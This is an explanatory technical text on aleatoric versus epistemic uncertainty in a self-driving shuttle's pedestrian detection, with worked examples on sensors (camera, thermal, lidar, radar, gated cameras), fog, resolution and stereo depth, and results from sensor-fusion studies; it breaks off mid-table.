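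This quantity cannot be negative. Fix any pair of readings, and write $q(y)$ for the probability of an answer given the camera alone and $r(y)$ for its probability given both sensors. Because $\ln t$ never exceeds $t-1$,

$$\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{r(y)} \le \sum_y r(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{r(y)}-1\right) \le 1-1 = 0$$

Reversing the fraction reverses the sign, so the average in the identity is zero or more for every pair of readings, and zero only if the second reading leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second sensor therefore never raises the noise on average. A simpler argument for this is that an ideal model could always ignore the extra reading.

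In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) use the identity to justify a system that requests another type of measurement when aleatoric uncertainty dominates and more training examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates. They point out that the gain is zero when the new measurement adds no information about $Y$ to the old ones. For example, a second cable carrying the same image would give no gain.

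### A camera and a thermal sensor

In an illustrative example, a person is on the path in half of all cases. The camera's detector is right 80% of the time and the thermal sensor's detector 90% of the time, whether or not anyone is there. Their errors are independent given whether a person is there, which would not hold if one condition, such as heavy rain, degraded both. In 1,000 cases, the readings are distributed as follows:

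| Camera | Thermal sensor | Person present | Nobody there | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 360 | 10 | Person | 10 |
| Person | Nobody | 40 | 90 | Nobody | 40 |
| Nobody | Person | 90 | 40 | Person | 40 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 10 | 360 | Nobody | 10 |

The 360 in the top row, for example, is 500 people × 0.8 × 0.9. With the camera alone, the best model is wrong in 200 of the 1,000 cases, so the noise floor is 20%. With both sensors it is wrong in 100, and the floor is 10%.

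Adding the thermal sensor to the camera cuts the entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.36. The two readings match in 74% of cases, which leaves 0.18 bits of uncertainty, and conflict in the other 26%, which leaves 0.89 bits, so the weighted average is 0.36. On its own, the thermal sensor would provide 0.53 bits about the person, since it cuts the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47. It adds only 0.36 bits for a shuttle that already has the camera.

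Adding the camera doesn't lower the 10% floor that the thermal sensor would reach alone, because the "best answer" column matches the thermal reading in every row. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a paper on diagnosing scrapie in sheep, works through the general case. For any given reading, the unavoidable error is the smaller of the two counts, "person" and "nobody". A new feature splits the cases with that reading into two groups. The smaller counts in the two groups can add up to less than the original smaller count, but never to more.

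When the thermal sensor reports a person, there is a person in 450 cases and nobody in 50. The camera splits these cases into two groups, with counts of 360 and 10 in one and 90 and 40 in the other. The smaller counts still add up to 50, because "nobody" is the less likely answer in both groups. The same paper warns that a feature's contribution cannot be judged in isolation, and that a "league table" of features has to be built up one feature at a time. Here, adding the thermal sensor to the camera halves the floor, but adding the camera to the thermal sensor leaves it unchanged.

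The camera does lower the entropy, though, from 0.47 bits to 0.36. It splits the thermal sensor's answers, which are all 90% certain, into some that are 97% certain and some that are 69% certain. Whether this helps depends on the decision. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the loss function determines which uncertainty measure to use. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the model's current beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a number, this gives the variance. If the task is to state a probability and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, it gives the entropy. If all wrong answers count equally, it gives the noise floor.

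The next table shows four measures for the same 1,000 cases. The last column uses the loss from the example with images of the hedge, which is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

| Inputs | Noise floor | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Total loss, misses costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 500 |
| Camera | 20% | 0.72 | 0.160 | 500 |
| Thermal sensor | 10% | 0.47 | 0.090 | 500 |
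| Both | 10% | 0.36 | 0.075 | 240 |

With these losses, braking is the better choice whenever the chance of a person exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Neither sensor alone can bring the chance below that. When the thermal sensor detects nobody, the chance of a person is still 10%, so the best model brakes every time, as it would with no sensor. When both sensors detect nobody, the chance is under 3% and the shuttle can drive on. Adding the camera therefore cuts the loss by more than half, even though it did not lower the noise floor.

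Something similar happens when people are rarer, say present in 1 case in 10. Always answering "nobody" is then wrong 10% of the time, and neither sensor alone improves on that. Using both lowers the noise floor to 4.6%, because it takes reports of a person from both sensors to outweigh the low starting probability. At 50:50 odds, adding the camera doesn't lower the floor, so an engineer who checked only that case would have removed the camera.

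### When a second reading adds doubt

The identity holds on average, so another sensor can still increase uncertainty in a particular case. Suppose the shuttle's camera reports a person. The chance that someone is there is 80%, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the thermal sensor then reports nobody, the chance drops to 40 in 130, or 31%, and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits.

*A Note About Negative Information* (2021) describes how the statistician Dennis Lindley handled negative information when he measured the value of experiments. The information from one result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, which can be negative. Someone planning an experiment wants the average over all possible results, which cannot be negative. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the same applies to training, where a particular batch of new data can leave a model less certain than before.

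*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating the two types of uncertainty in classifiers, gives an example from property sales. An online platform lists a 1,000-square-foot flat for $10 million. Judging by size and price alone, it has almost no chance of selling, so there is very little uncertainty. Once the model learns that the flat is a penthouse on Park Avenue in New York, the chance of a sale may move close to 50%, where uncertainty is highest.

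The thermal sensor helps in these cases, even though it raises the uncertainty. Without it, the shuttle would have braked in all 130 cases where only the camera reports a person, and in 90 of them nobody was there. The camera's 80% was correct as an average over 500 cases but badly wrong for these 130. A thermal reading that conflicts with the camera is also more informative than one that agrees. Measured by the average inside the identity, the conflicting reading carries 0.82 bits and the agreeing one 0.20 bits. A safety team that accepted a sensor only if it reduced the uncertainty in every test case would reject the thermal sensor because it corrected the camera.

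### Distance and other continuous quantities

The shuttle also needs to know how far away a person is, and for a quantity like distance engineers usually work with the variance. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive the equivalent formula for a feature missing from the data, and give a missing radar or lidar in a self-driving car as an example. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) For a distance $D$ and a camera reading $x_1$,

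$$\mathrm{Var}(D|x_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(D|x_1,X_2)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[D|x_1,X_2]\right)$$

where both terms on the right average over the values that $X_2$ could take, given $x_1$. The first term is the average variance left when both sensors are available. The second is the amount by which the best estimate moves around as the second reading changes, and it is what the extra sensor removes.

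Suppose a figure in the image could equally well be an adult at 15 metres or a child at 10 metres, and that in either case the distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best single estimate from the camera is 12.5 metres, where almost certainly nobody is standing. The variance is $1 + 2.5^2 = 7.25$, a standard deviation of about 2.7 metres. A crude radar that can only tell the nearer possibility from the farther one removes the $2.5^2$ term and leaves a variance of 1. The shuttle needs 11.5 metres to stop from full speed, so it could stop for the adult but not for the child.

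The formula also applies when the new sensor is a better version of the old one. Gruber and colleagues treat a low-resolution image as an imperfect copy of the scene. The lost detail adds a term of the same form to the variance. As the errors in a measurement grow, the measurement eventually becomes no better than a missing one.

However, average variance can miss the benefit of a sensor. Suppose that the shuttle's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 1 metre when the lens is dry and 3 metres when it is wet, and that the lens is wet 20% of the time. A moisture sensor does not change the best estimate of the distance, so the second term is zero, the average variance is 2.6 with or without the sensor, and the sensor seems worthless. But an engineer without it would quote a standard deviation of 1.6 metres every time, which is too cautious when the lens is dry and dangerously confident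 when it is wet. Entropy would reflect the sensor's benefit. Gruber and colleagues point out that ordinary training would not select such a feature, although it may matter for quantifying uncertainty.

### The price in ignorance

Everything so far assumes a model that knows the true probabilities. A second sensor has a drawback when the model has to learn them. Young gives an extreme example. Let the truth $Y$ and a hidden fact $J$ be two independent coin flips, and let the sensor read 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Before the reading, the uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit, and it is all noise because knowing $J$ would not help. The reading leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit but turns all of it into ignorance, because anyone who knew $J$ could now work out $Y$ exactly.

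A thermal camera can behave in this way, because some show warm objects as bright and others as dark. Without information about which setting was in use, a model could not distinguish a warm person on a cool path from a cool post on a warm path. The camera would have removed the noise without making the shuttle any safer. One labelled picture would be enough to identify the setting, if that were the only thing to learn.

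Usually there is much more to learn. Hoarau and colleagues derive an approximation for the ignorance that remains as training data accumulate. If $\Theta_i$ is the model's uncertain estimate of the probability $p_i$ of answer $i$, the ignorance is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Theta_i)}{p_i}$$

and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The formula can be turned into a price for the shuttle. Suppose the model learns a separate rate for each combination of readings. With $m$ examples of a combination, the variance of its estimated rate is about $p(1-p)/m$, and the sum comes to $1/(2m)$ whatever the rate is. Averaged over $C$ combinations and $n$ examples, the ignorance is about $C/(2n)$ in natural units, or $C/(1.4n)$ bits.

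With one yes-or-no sensor $C$ is 2, and with two it is 4, so the second sensor adds very little ignorance. But if each sensor had 100 distinguishable readings, one sensor would have 100 combinations and two would have 10,000. With 100,000 examples, the ignorance would rise from about 0.0007 bits to 0.07. Total uncertainty would still fall if the second sensor removed 0.36 bits of noise. With 10,000 examples there would be an average of one per combination, too few for the approximation to hold and too few to learn much from. Neural networks do better than this because they apply what they learn from one image to similar ones, but their inputs also have far more than 100 possible readings.

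Even in the small example, a system with both sensors can do worse than one with only the thermal sensor. Take a learner that gives the answer it has seen most often for each combination of readings, and guesses if there is a tie or the combination is new. After ten random training examples, its expected error is 11.5% with the thermal sensor alone and 14.3% with both sensors. The noise floor is 10% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from limited training data. Most of it arises when the readings conflict, because each of the two conflicting combinations occurs only 13% of the time and gives the weakest evidence about the right answer. After 100 examples, the error is about 10.8% with both sensors and almost 10% with the thermal sensor alone. Even with ten examples, both sensors together do much better than the camera alone, which has an expected error of 24.6%.

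Engineers have long known that adding features beyond a certain number increases a trained classifier's errors. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* calls this the "peaking phenomenon", or Hughes paradox. The usual explanation is that a limited dataset gives only imperfect estimates of the probabilities.

In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) measured the trade between noise and ignorance on house prices in Ames, Iowa. They predicted a range for each price that should contain the true one 90% of the time, first from two features and then from all 80. The extra features reduced the average width of the range from about $95,000 to $56,000. Their method builds each range from estimates of the noise and the ignorance, weighted to fit held-out data. The ratio of ignorance to noise rose from 0.03 to 7.7 with the extra features. If those ratios held for the average range, the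 part due to noise fell from about $92,000 to $6,000, while the part due to ignorance rose from about $3,000 to $49,000.

When Azizi and colleagues kept all the features but only half of the training data, the ratio was 14, and with a fifth of the data it was 250. The ratio should rise with less data, but the 250 deserves little trust because it rests on a weight of 100, the largest their search allowed. They also caution that the weight depends on how the two original estimates were scaled. The drop in width is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how the method divides the total.

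### More examples, more features, less noise

Heiss and colleagues summarise the expected effects in a table, which is given here in the terms used for the shuttle.

| Change | Effect on ignorance | Effect on noise |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Falls | None |
| Better prior knowledge built into the model | Falls | None |
| More features per example | Usually rises | Falls if the features are informative, otherwise unchanged |
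| Less noise in the data | Falls | Falls strongly |

They stress that the table describes averages, as the penthouse example shows. Reducing the noise, for example with a more sensitive camera, lowers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because cleaner examples are also easier to learn from. If the model already has plenty of data, cleaner data has little epistemic uncertainty left to remove.

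The rows differ in how much evidence supports them. Heiss and colleagues tested the first row on six text-classification datasets. With a large ensemble of models, their estimate of ignorance fell significantly on all six as training data increased. Their estimate of the noise should have stayed constant, but it rose on some datasets and fell on others, which they attribute to the noise estimate being poor when ignorance is high. For the row on features, they cite the work on house prices, which shares two authors with their paper, and call for many more experiments.

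Heiss and colleagues avoid the phrase "more data" because it can mean either more rows or more columns in a spreadsheet of training data. More rows reduce ignorance, whereas more columns reduce noise and tend to increase ignorance. The usual advice to reduce ignorance by collecting more data and to accept noise considers only rows.

This distinction depends on what counts as one example. Heiss and colleagues illustrate this with repeated measurements of hospital patients. Measuring more often adds columns if each patient is one example, and rows if each measurement is. The same applies to the shuttle's video. If an engineer treats each crossing as one example and gives the detector ten frames of it, the extra frames are features. Combining them can average out some of the random variation in the pixels, which lowers the noise floor on the dark path. If the engineer instead adds the ten frames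 to the training set as separate pictures, they are extra examples, and the noise floor stays the same because the detector still has to decide from one noisy frame at a time.

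## The limits of a single camera and what other sensors recover

The worked example with a camera and a thermal sensor assumed that one detector is right 80% of the time and the other 90%. On a real vehicle, these accuracies depend on how much light reaches each pixel, how many pixels cover a person, how well the system can judge distance, and how much contrast fog removes. Each of these limits is described by a formula that contains something a designer can change.

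### Light

If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, photon noise gives the count a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the average count divided by its standard deviation) is also $\sqrt{N}$.

With 100 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10, so the noise is 10% of the brightness. With 1,600 photons, the ratio is 40 and the noise is 2.5%. Suppose the hedge and the man's coat are equally bright on average, but the leaves differ in brightness by 5% while the coat is uniform. At 100 photons, the noise is twice as large as the pattern that separates leaves from cloth, and at 1,600 it is half as large. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but also blurs the pattern.

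The camera's electronics also add noise. If that noise is equivalent to 3 photons, a pixel that collects $N$ photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of $N/\sqrt{N+3^2}$. At 9 photons, the electronics lower the ratio from 3 to 2.1, but at 1,600 photons they make almost no difference, so quieter electronics help most in low light.

Going from 100 photons to 1,600 takes 16 times as much light. The count rises in proportion to exposure time, pixel area and scene brightness. Lengthening the exposure alone would mean going from 10 to 160 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would move 22 cm and smear across the image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also cannot expose for longer than 33 milliseconds. A designer might instead double the exposure to 20 milliseconds, double the brightness of the lamps, and use pixels twice as wide, with four times the area. The wider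 pixels give a coarser picture unless the lens is larger too.

### Resolution

The height of a person in an image, in pixels, is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $H$ is the person's real height, $Z$ is the distance, and $f$ is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of a pixel. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall covers about 20 pixels at 100 metres. With 2,400 pixels, the same person covers 41. Doubling the width of the pixels behind the same lens would reduce 20 pixels to 10.

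A longer focal length narrows the field of view. The recording car in *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) has a camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 77 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 1,200 pixels. A lens twice as long on the same chip would cover only 44 degrees, and the camera would miss people at the sides of the road. Doubling the resolution while keeping the full view takes four times as many pixels. Such cameras exist, and the research vehicle in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) carries one long-range camera with 16.2 million pixels and six surround cameras with 7.1 million each.

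Whether 20 pixels at 100 metres is a problem depends on the vehicle's speed. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) calculates the distance for a comfortable stop, in metres, as $sr/3.6 + s^2/(250\mu)$, where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second, a car needs 81 metres on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.75$) and 188 metres on a wet road ($\mu = 0.25$). A person 188 metres away covers 11 pixels. The shuttle needs to detect people at only 15 metres, where an adult covers 136 pixels.

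Detectors perform much worse on small figures. For *R-LiViT*, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from a mast at three German intersections and trained several detectors on the images. They report average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it raises false alarms. In daylight, the detector YOLOv8 scored 74 on large objects, 49 on medium ones and 19 on small ones, which cover less than about 32 by 32 pixels. Missing information does not account for the whole gap, because the score also requires a closely fitting box, and a two-pixel error matters more for a small object.

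### Distance

The formula for height also explains why the camera could confuse an adult at 15 metres with a child at 10. It uses $H$ and $Z$ only as the ratio $H/Z$, so an adult of 1.7 metres and a child of 1.13 metres would both cover 136 pixels at those distances. A detector can use other clues, such as body proportions or the point where the feet touch the ground, but these fail when a parked car hides the feet.

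A second camera beside the first resolves the ambiguity. If the two are a distance $B$ apart, a point at distance $Z$ appears at positions in the two images that differ by $d = fB/Z$ pixels, which engineers call the disparity. Solving for distance gives $Z = fB/d$. A small matching error $\sigma$ in the disparity therefore produces an error in distance of

$$\sigma_Z = \frac{Z^2\sigma}{fB}$$

For two cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the disparity at 50 metres is 7.2 pixels, and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel gives a depth error of about 1.7 metres. The depth error grows with the square of the distance, so at 15 metres it is only 16 cm. A wider spacing or a longer focal length reduces it in proportion. Placing the cameras at opposite sides of a vehicle 2 metres wide would reduce the depth error at 50 metres to 26 cm.

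A wide spacing between the cameras makes them harder to mount. If one camera twists sideways by a twentieth of a degree, its image shifts by about one pixel, and every distance near 50 metres is wrong by roughly 7 metres. Unlike the matching error, this error has the same direction in every picture, so averaging more pictures does not remove it.

A single moving camera can also recover distance if it takes several pictures. At full speed, the shuttle travels 2.3 metres in a third of a second. In that time, the adult's image would grow from 136 pixels to 161, and the child's from 136 to 177. The method assumes that the person is not moving towards or away from the shuttle, and it uses up two-thirds of the 3.5 metres the shuttle has to spare.

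### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and scatter other light into it. The contrast between an object and its surroundings falls with distance $d$ as

$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $\beta$ measures the density of the fog. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard definition of visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, which gives $\ln(20)/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre therefore means a visibility of 100 metres. In that fog, 22% of the contrast is left at 50 metres and 64% at 15 metres.

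Fog makes the image paler but not darker, so the photon noise stays about the same while the pattern's contrast falls. At 50 metres, where 22% of the contrast remains, a camera would have to collect about 20 times as many photons for the pattern to stand out as clearly as it would without fog. Brighter headlamps are a poor way to get them, because much of the extra light scatters back from the fog into the lens. Software that removes haze cannot, in principle, add information about the person, because its output depends only on the image.

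Panwar and colleagues tested how far better-suited training can undo the damage fog does to detection. They built about 660 scenes in a driving simulator, rendered each in clear air and in fog at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and measured how well a detector found the vehicles. The scenes contained no pedestrians.

| Images used for training and testing | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
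|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, tested on foggy ones | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| The same detector after the best haze removal | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Trained and tested on foggy images | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The detector scored 69.2 on clear images. In dense fog it lost 42 points, and training on foggy images recovered about 37 of them, so most of the loss that looked like noise came from the model's lack of training on fog. This result probably overstates the camera's ability in fog, since the moderate fog hid cluttered backgrounds but left every labelled vehicle within the visible range, which made the task easier than in clear air. In dense fog, visibility was shorter than the 100 metres to which the team labelled vehicles, and the score did not fully recover. When visibility is shorter than the distance at which the system must detect people, an operator can only shorten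 that distance or use a sensor that fog affects less.

### What other sensors measure

A thermal camera records infrared radiation at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, which warm objects emit themselves. It needs no external light, so the photon counts on the dark path do not affect it. But a person stands out only if their surface is warmer or cooler than the background, so contrast is poor on a hot afternoon, or in winter when the outside of a thick coat is close to air temperature. According to *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025), thermal images also lack colour and often have weaker edges and texture than ordinary images.

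Installing a thermal camera brings further problems. Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026), in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, had to mount theirs on the roof because a windscreen blocks thermal radiation. Its image was 640 pixels wide and covered 75 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 420 pixels, so a person at 100 metres would be only 7 pixels tall. The ordinary camera stood beside it, and the two images lined up exactly at only one distance, set at 20 metres. If two cameras were 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, and their images were aligned at 20 metres, the images of a person at 100 metres would be 5 pixels out of line, almost the width of the person's body.

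Bouzoulas and colleagues used a thermal camera to label training data, not to detect people while driving. They drove around Helsinki and Espoo at night for 60 hours, automatically detected people in the thermal images, copied the boxes to the ordinary images, and trained a detector for the ordinary camera on them. It outperformed both off-the-shelf detectors and detectors trained further on a small hand-labelled set of images. The thermal camera thus reduced the epistemic uncertainty of a detector that never receives thermal images, but only a thermal camera on the vehicle using the detector could reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

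Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but it samples the scene sparsely. The lidar in *MUSES* has an average spacing of 0.2 degrees between beams. At that spacing, a person half a metre wide would receive about 300 points at 15 metres and about 7 at 100 metres. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the share of pedestrians found only by the camera was more than twice the corresponding share of cars, with each of three camera detectors. Range depends partly on the choice of lidar, and those in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* reach more than 400 metres on average.

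Fog weakens lidar returns because the pulse crosses it twice. The returning power falls as $e^{-2\alpha R}$ at range $R$, where $\alpha$ is the lidar counterpart of $\beta$. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 5% of the power is left at 50 metres. Droplets near the vehicle also reflect pulses and create false points. In the real fog that Brödermann and colleagues recorded, 22% of the labelled objects returned no lidar points.

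Radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost unaffected because the droplets are only 1 to 40 micrometres across. It measures an object's distance, and its speed from the change in frequency of the returning wave. But it locates objects poorly from side to side. The radar in *MUSES* has a horizontal resolution of 0.9 degrees, or about 0.8 metres at 50 metres, so at that distance it would merge two people standing together. Radar returns are also sparse, which *ESAFusion* (2026) gives as one reason why radar and camera together usually perform worse than radar and lidar.

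*CLOCs-R* (2026) describes a dataset on which a radar-only detector outperformed a lidar detector in heavy snow. On another dataset it describes, a radar detector became markedly less accurate when researchers removed the speed measurements. Someone standing still at the edge of the path has no speed relative to the ground, so the detector lacks that evidence for them.

Gated cameras combine a flash of near-infrared light with a precisely timed shutter. Light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres and back. If the shutter stays closed for the first 200 nanoseconds, the camera records none of the flash reflected by fog within 30 metres, which removes most of the glare that limits headlamps in fog. The remaining light is still weakened by crossing the fog twice. In daylight the camera must detect the flash against sunlight, and it records no colour.

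### Fused detectors at night and in bad weather

Brödermann and colleagues compared sensors on the same scenes, recorded while driving around Switzerland in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, by day and by night. They used 1,500 labelled scenes for training and 750 for testing. The same type of neural network assigned every pixel to a class, such as road or person, and separated individual people and vehicles. Its score out of 100, called panoptic quality, depends on how many objects and regions it finds and how closely their outlines match the labels. The event camera in the table reports changes in brightness at each pixel and works well in very bright and very dark scenes.

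| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

At night, the three extra sensors raised the score by 10.3 points, to the level the camera alone reached by day. They added only 3.8 points in fog, where lidar is weak. The event camera on its own added almost nothing in snow, perhaps because falling flakes also change the brightness.

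The labels in *MUSES* give a second measure of what the camera misses. Annotators first labelled each image using the image alone. They then corrected the labels using lidar, event data, neighbouring frames and a daytime picture of the same place, which gave about one and a half times as many objects. A camera-only network scored 58.0 against the first set of labels and 46.9 against the second. A team that tests its camera only against labels drawn from the camera's own images will overestimate the camera's performance, because those labels leave out people whom nobody can make out in the image.

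*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) tested pedestrian detection on real recordings from northern Europe. Detectors had to locate each person in three dimensions, which meant judging distance as well as spotting the person. For people within 30 metres, a detector using a single ordinary camera scored 26 by day and 25 by night. Darkness made little difference at that range, and the low scores probably reflect the difficulty of judging distance from one image. A lidar detector scored 69 at night at the same range. Between 50 and 80 metres, the camera detector's score fell from 10 by day to 2 by night. But it is a much older design than the best detectors that combine sensors, so part of any gap between them comes from better networks rather than better sensors.

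Palladin and colleagues also added sensors to their own network one at a time, which is a fairer test. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score from 28.6 to 35.0 by day, but only from 20.8 to 20.95 at night. Adding a gated camera as well raised the night score to 26.9. In a separate comparison, the gated camera scored 3.5 points higher than the ordinary one at night and 2.9 points lower by day.

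The full set of sensors helped most at long range, where the shuttle needs it least. In fog, the complete system scored 34 for pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres away, twice the score of the best system with only a camera and lidar. Within 30 metres, the two systems scored 83 and 79 in fog, and 75.5 and 74.2 at night. An operator whose vehicle must detect people at 15 metres would get most of the benefit from the first sensor that measures distance, and very little from the third and fourth.

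Mirlach and colleagues got mixed results with thermal cameras. They trained one detector on ordinary images and another on thermal ones, then merged the two lists of detections and removed near duplicates. They repeated this for three types of detector, always in clear weather. At night, the average precision over all classes rose for two types, from 32.3 to 34.0 and from 32.7 to 34.5, and fell for the third, from 25.0 to 20.5. By day, it fell for all three.

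The proportion of people found rose in every case, by 6 to 8 percentage points at night. Merging two lists of detections nearly always finds more people, and the measure ignores the false alarms that come with them, so this is not clearly the more important result for safety. The detectors did worse on thermal images alone than on ordinary ones, even at night. The thermal camera had fewer pixels, and all the detectors were first trained on ordinary colour photographs, so the comparison reflects epistemic uncertainty about thermal images as well as noise.

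An extra sensor can also make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to detectors that use lidar and radar to find cars. They sorted their test recordings by whether the camera image was clean, partly obscured by snow, rain or fog, or completely obscured. Adding the camera raised one detector's score from 77.0 to 81.5 when images were clean, but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 when they were completely obscured. A second detector's score fell from 38.8 to 25.4 with completely obscured images.

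An ideal model would have ignored a useless image, so the loss occurred because the network had not learned when to disregard the camera. Park and colleagues then trained part of the network to estimate the reliability of each image region. With this addition, the first detector scored 59.0 on the obscured images, the same as without a camera, and 82.1 on the partly obscured ones, up from 78.4.

In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score by only about 1 point at every density, from 65.5 to 66.3 in the densest fog. Their radar covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles, which would limit any gain. The version with radar also received 13 more rounds of training, so the gain may not come from the radar.

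### Physical floors and purchasing decisions

*Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible "for a given measurement process", and the buyer chooses that process. The table below separates what physics fixes from what the operator can buy for the shuttle's camera viewing a person 15 metres away. The photon count is illustrative.

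| Limit | At 15 metres | What physics fixes | What the operator can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 photons a pixel, a ratio of 3 | The random arrival of photons | Lamps, a larger lens, larger pixels, a thermal camera |
| Resolution | 136 pixels for an adult | Blur from the wave nature of light | A longer lens or more pixels |
| Distance | No fixed scale from one image | The ambiguity of a single still image | A second camera (error about 16 cm) or lidar |
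| Fog with 100 m visibility | 64% of contrast left | The scattering of visible light | Radar |

How close a designer can get to the floor differs greatly between sensors. Light passing through a lens opening 4 millimetres wide spreads by about 0.0002 radians, a fifth of a pixel at a focal length of 1,200 pixels, so this camera's resolution depends almost entirely on what the operator paid for. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than those of visible light, so the same effect limits radar much more. A single radar antenna would have to be nearly 5 metres wide to separate objects as finely as one pixel of the camera does, and no shuttle has room for it. Radar's coarse sideways resolution is therefore a floor in practice, even though its price keeps falling for other reasons, such as range.

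Only the constraint in the table's first row is serious for the man in the dark coat, because he covers enough pixels and the night was clear. A camera with four times as many pixels, each half as wide, would collect a quarter of the light per pixel and produce a noisier picture. Wider headlamp beams would raise the photon count directly, and a thermal camera would avoid the problem. Stereo cameras would give his distance only after the shuttle had detected him.

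The operator should also consider more than a sensor's price. A thermal camera must be mounted outside the windscreen and carefully aligned, and training requires labelled thermal images. Fog and dirt can affect several sensors together, so the benefits of adding sensors do not simply add up. Extra data also takes time to process. When Park and colleagues added a camera to one of their detectors, its speed fell from 5.4 to 4.3 pictures a second. With the shuttle at full speed, that delay of about 47 milliseconds per picture would use up 0.3 metres of the 3.5-metre margin.

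## Redundant sensors and shared causes of error

Fog, rain or a splash of mud can degrade several of the shuttle's sensors at once, so how much another sensor helps depends on which failures it shares with the ones already installed. Engineers use "redundancy" to mean extra frames from one camera, a second identical camera or a different kind of sensor, although each protects against different failures.

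### Frames, spare cameras and different sensors

Suppose the software averages $n$ frames from one camera. Each pixel value contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is new in every frame, and an error with standard deviation $\tau$, which repeats in every frame. The variance of the error in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2$$

Averaging $n$ frames cuts the random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. On the dark path, where a pixel collects 9 photons and the signal-to-noise ratio is 3, averaging four frames raises the ratio to 6 and averaging 16 raises it to 12. Fog and a dirty lens affect every frame in the same way, so the error they cause stays the same however many frames are averaged.

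At 30 frames a second, 16 frames take just over half a second, which is longer than the shuttle can wait. The man also walks about 75 cm in that time, so the software has to line the frames up before averaging them, which is hard when noise hides him in each one. The camera's electronics also add noise once per frame. If that noise is equivalent to 3 photons, four frames give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.2, whereas one exposure four times as long would give 5.4.

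Extra frames help even less against ignorance. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate how much data a safety test needs, assuming that frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre and mostly unrelated after 10 metres. The shuttle moves 23 cm between frames and has only 3.5 metres to spare, so it never gets a largely independent view of the woman in the cape.

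A second identical camera reduces photon noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and makes it possible to measure the distance to objects. It also provides a backup if a cable breaks or mud gets on one lens. But both cameras record the same unlit path, and if the same detector processes both images, it will miss the cape in both.

A thermal camera fails for different physical reasons than an ordinary camera, but it can only partly replace one because it usually cannot read printed signs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) credits Cassel and colleagues with the term "incomplete" redundancy for this, and recommends judging redundancy more by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers than by the number of sensors.

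The table applies that advice to the shuttle. The entries are engineering judgements for this example.

| Cause of failure | More frames | Second identical camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise in the dark | Helps | Helps a little | Avoids it |
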